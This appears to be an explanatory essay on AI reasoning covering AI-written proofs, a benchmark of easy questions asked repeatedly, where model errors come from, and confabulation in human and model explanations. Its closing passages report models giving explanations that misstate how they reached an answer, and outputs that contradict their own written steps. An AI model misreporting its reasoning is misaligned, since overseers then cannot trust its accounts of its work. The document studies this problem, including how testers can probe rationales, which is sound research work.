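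A valid proof can also be a poor explanation. Aaronson expects mathematicians won't be satisfied with the Riemann proof until they can reconstruct its ideas themselves, which may take years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 AI-written papers and treats human understanding of their ideas as still to come. When Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new algorithm for connecting a network at the lowest cost, they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument and make it simpler and clearer.

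### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Strong models still fail some questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 of them, in groups of four close variants, and asked each one six times. A group's score estimates the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, 16 answers in total:

score = the product, over the four variants, of C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

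Here cⱼ is the number of right answers out of six for variant j, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. A single wrong answer to one variant lowers the group's score to C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%, even if every other answer is right.

The best five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on single answers, but their average group score was 85.8%. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems.

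Most of the wrong answers have little to do with written reasoning, since 73% came from misperceiving a picture. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle when a condition had been changed. This is close to what imitation would predict, because the argument fits a different question. In 42 of 132 slips on simple text procedures, the model derived the right result step by step and then wrote a different answer, so the written steps did not determine the answer. Most slips of this general kind came from the smallest models. These counts are approximate because a language model assigned the causes.

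The exam also contains evidence for reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking effort from high to low, its group score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on math and symbol tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. The extra reasoning clearly helped on tasks that take several steps, even ones that look trivial.

Uneven performance is weak evidence of imitation. The researchers picked questions that some model had failed, so the exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. People who can reason also get such questions wrong. Working without tools, individual raters correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set. One question that didn't make the final set asked about an invented event, and three of the four people who tried it answered with a real treaty.

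### People misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Psychologists call this kind of sincere but invented explanation confabulation. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the work as evidence that people's explanations after the fact serve to teach or convince a listener and may reveal little about the thinking that came before.

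A false report of one's reasons shows that the report is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the person can't reason. People who give false reasons for choosing a pair of stockings can still work out a budget. The same holds for models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, but it had done the addition.

However, the comparison does not justify trusting a rationale. The position of the stockings had swayed the shoppers, and the reasons they gave hid this. An invented explanation can hide a competent process, as with the addition, or a crude one, as with the stockings, and sound equally good either way. Nisbett and Wilson could tell that the shoppers' process was crude because they knew the stockings were identical. Someone testing the shop's model can get the same advantage by writing pairs of messages that differ only in whether they contain the word "charged".
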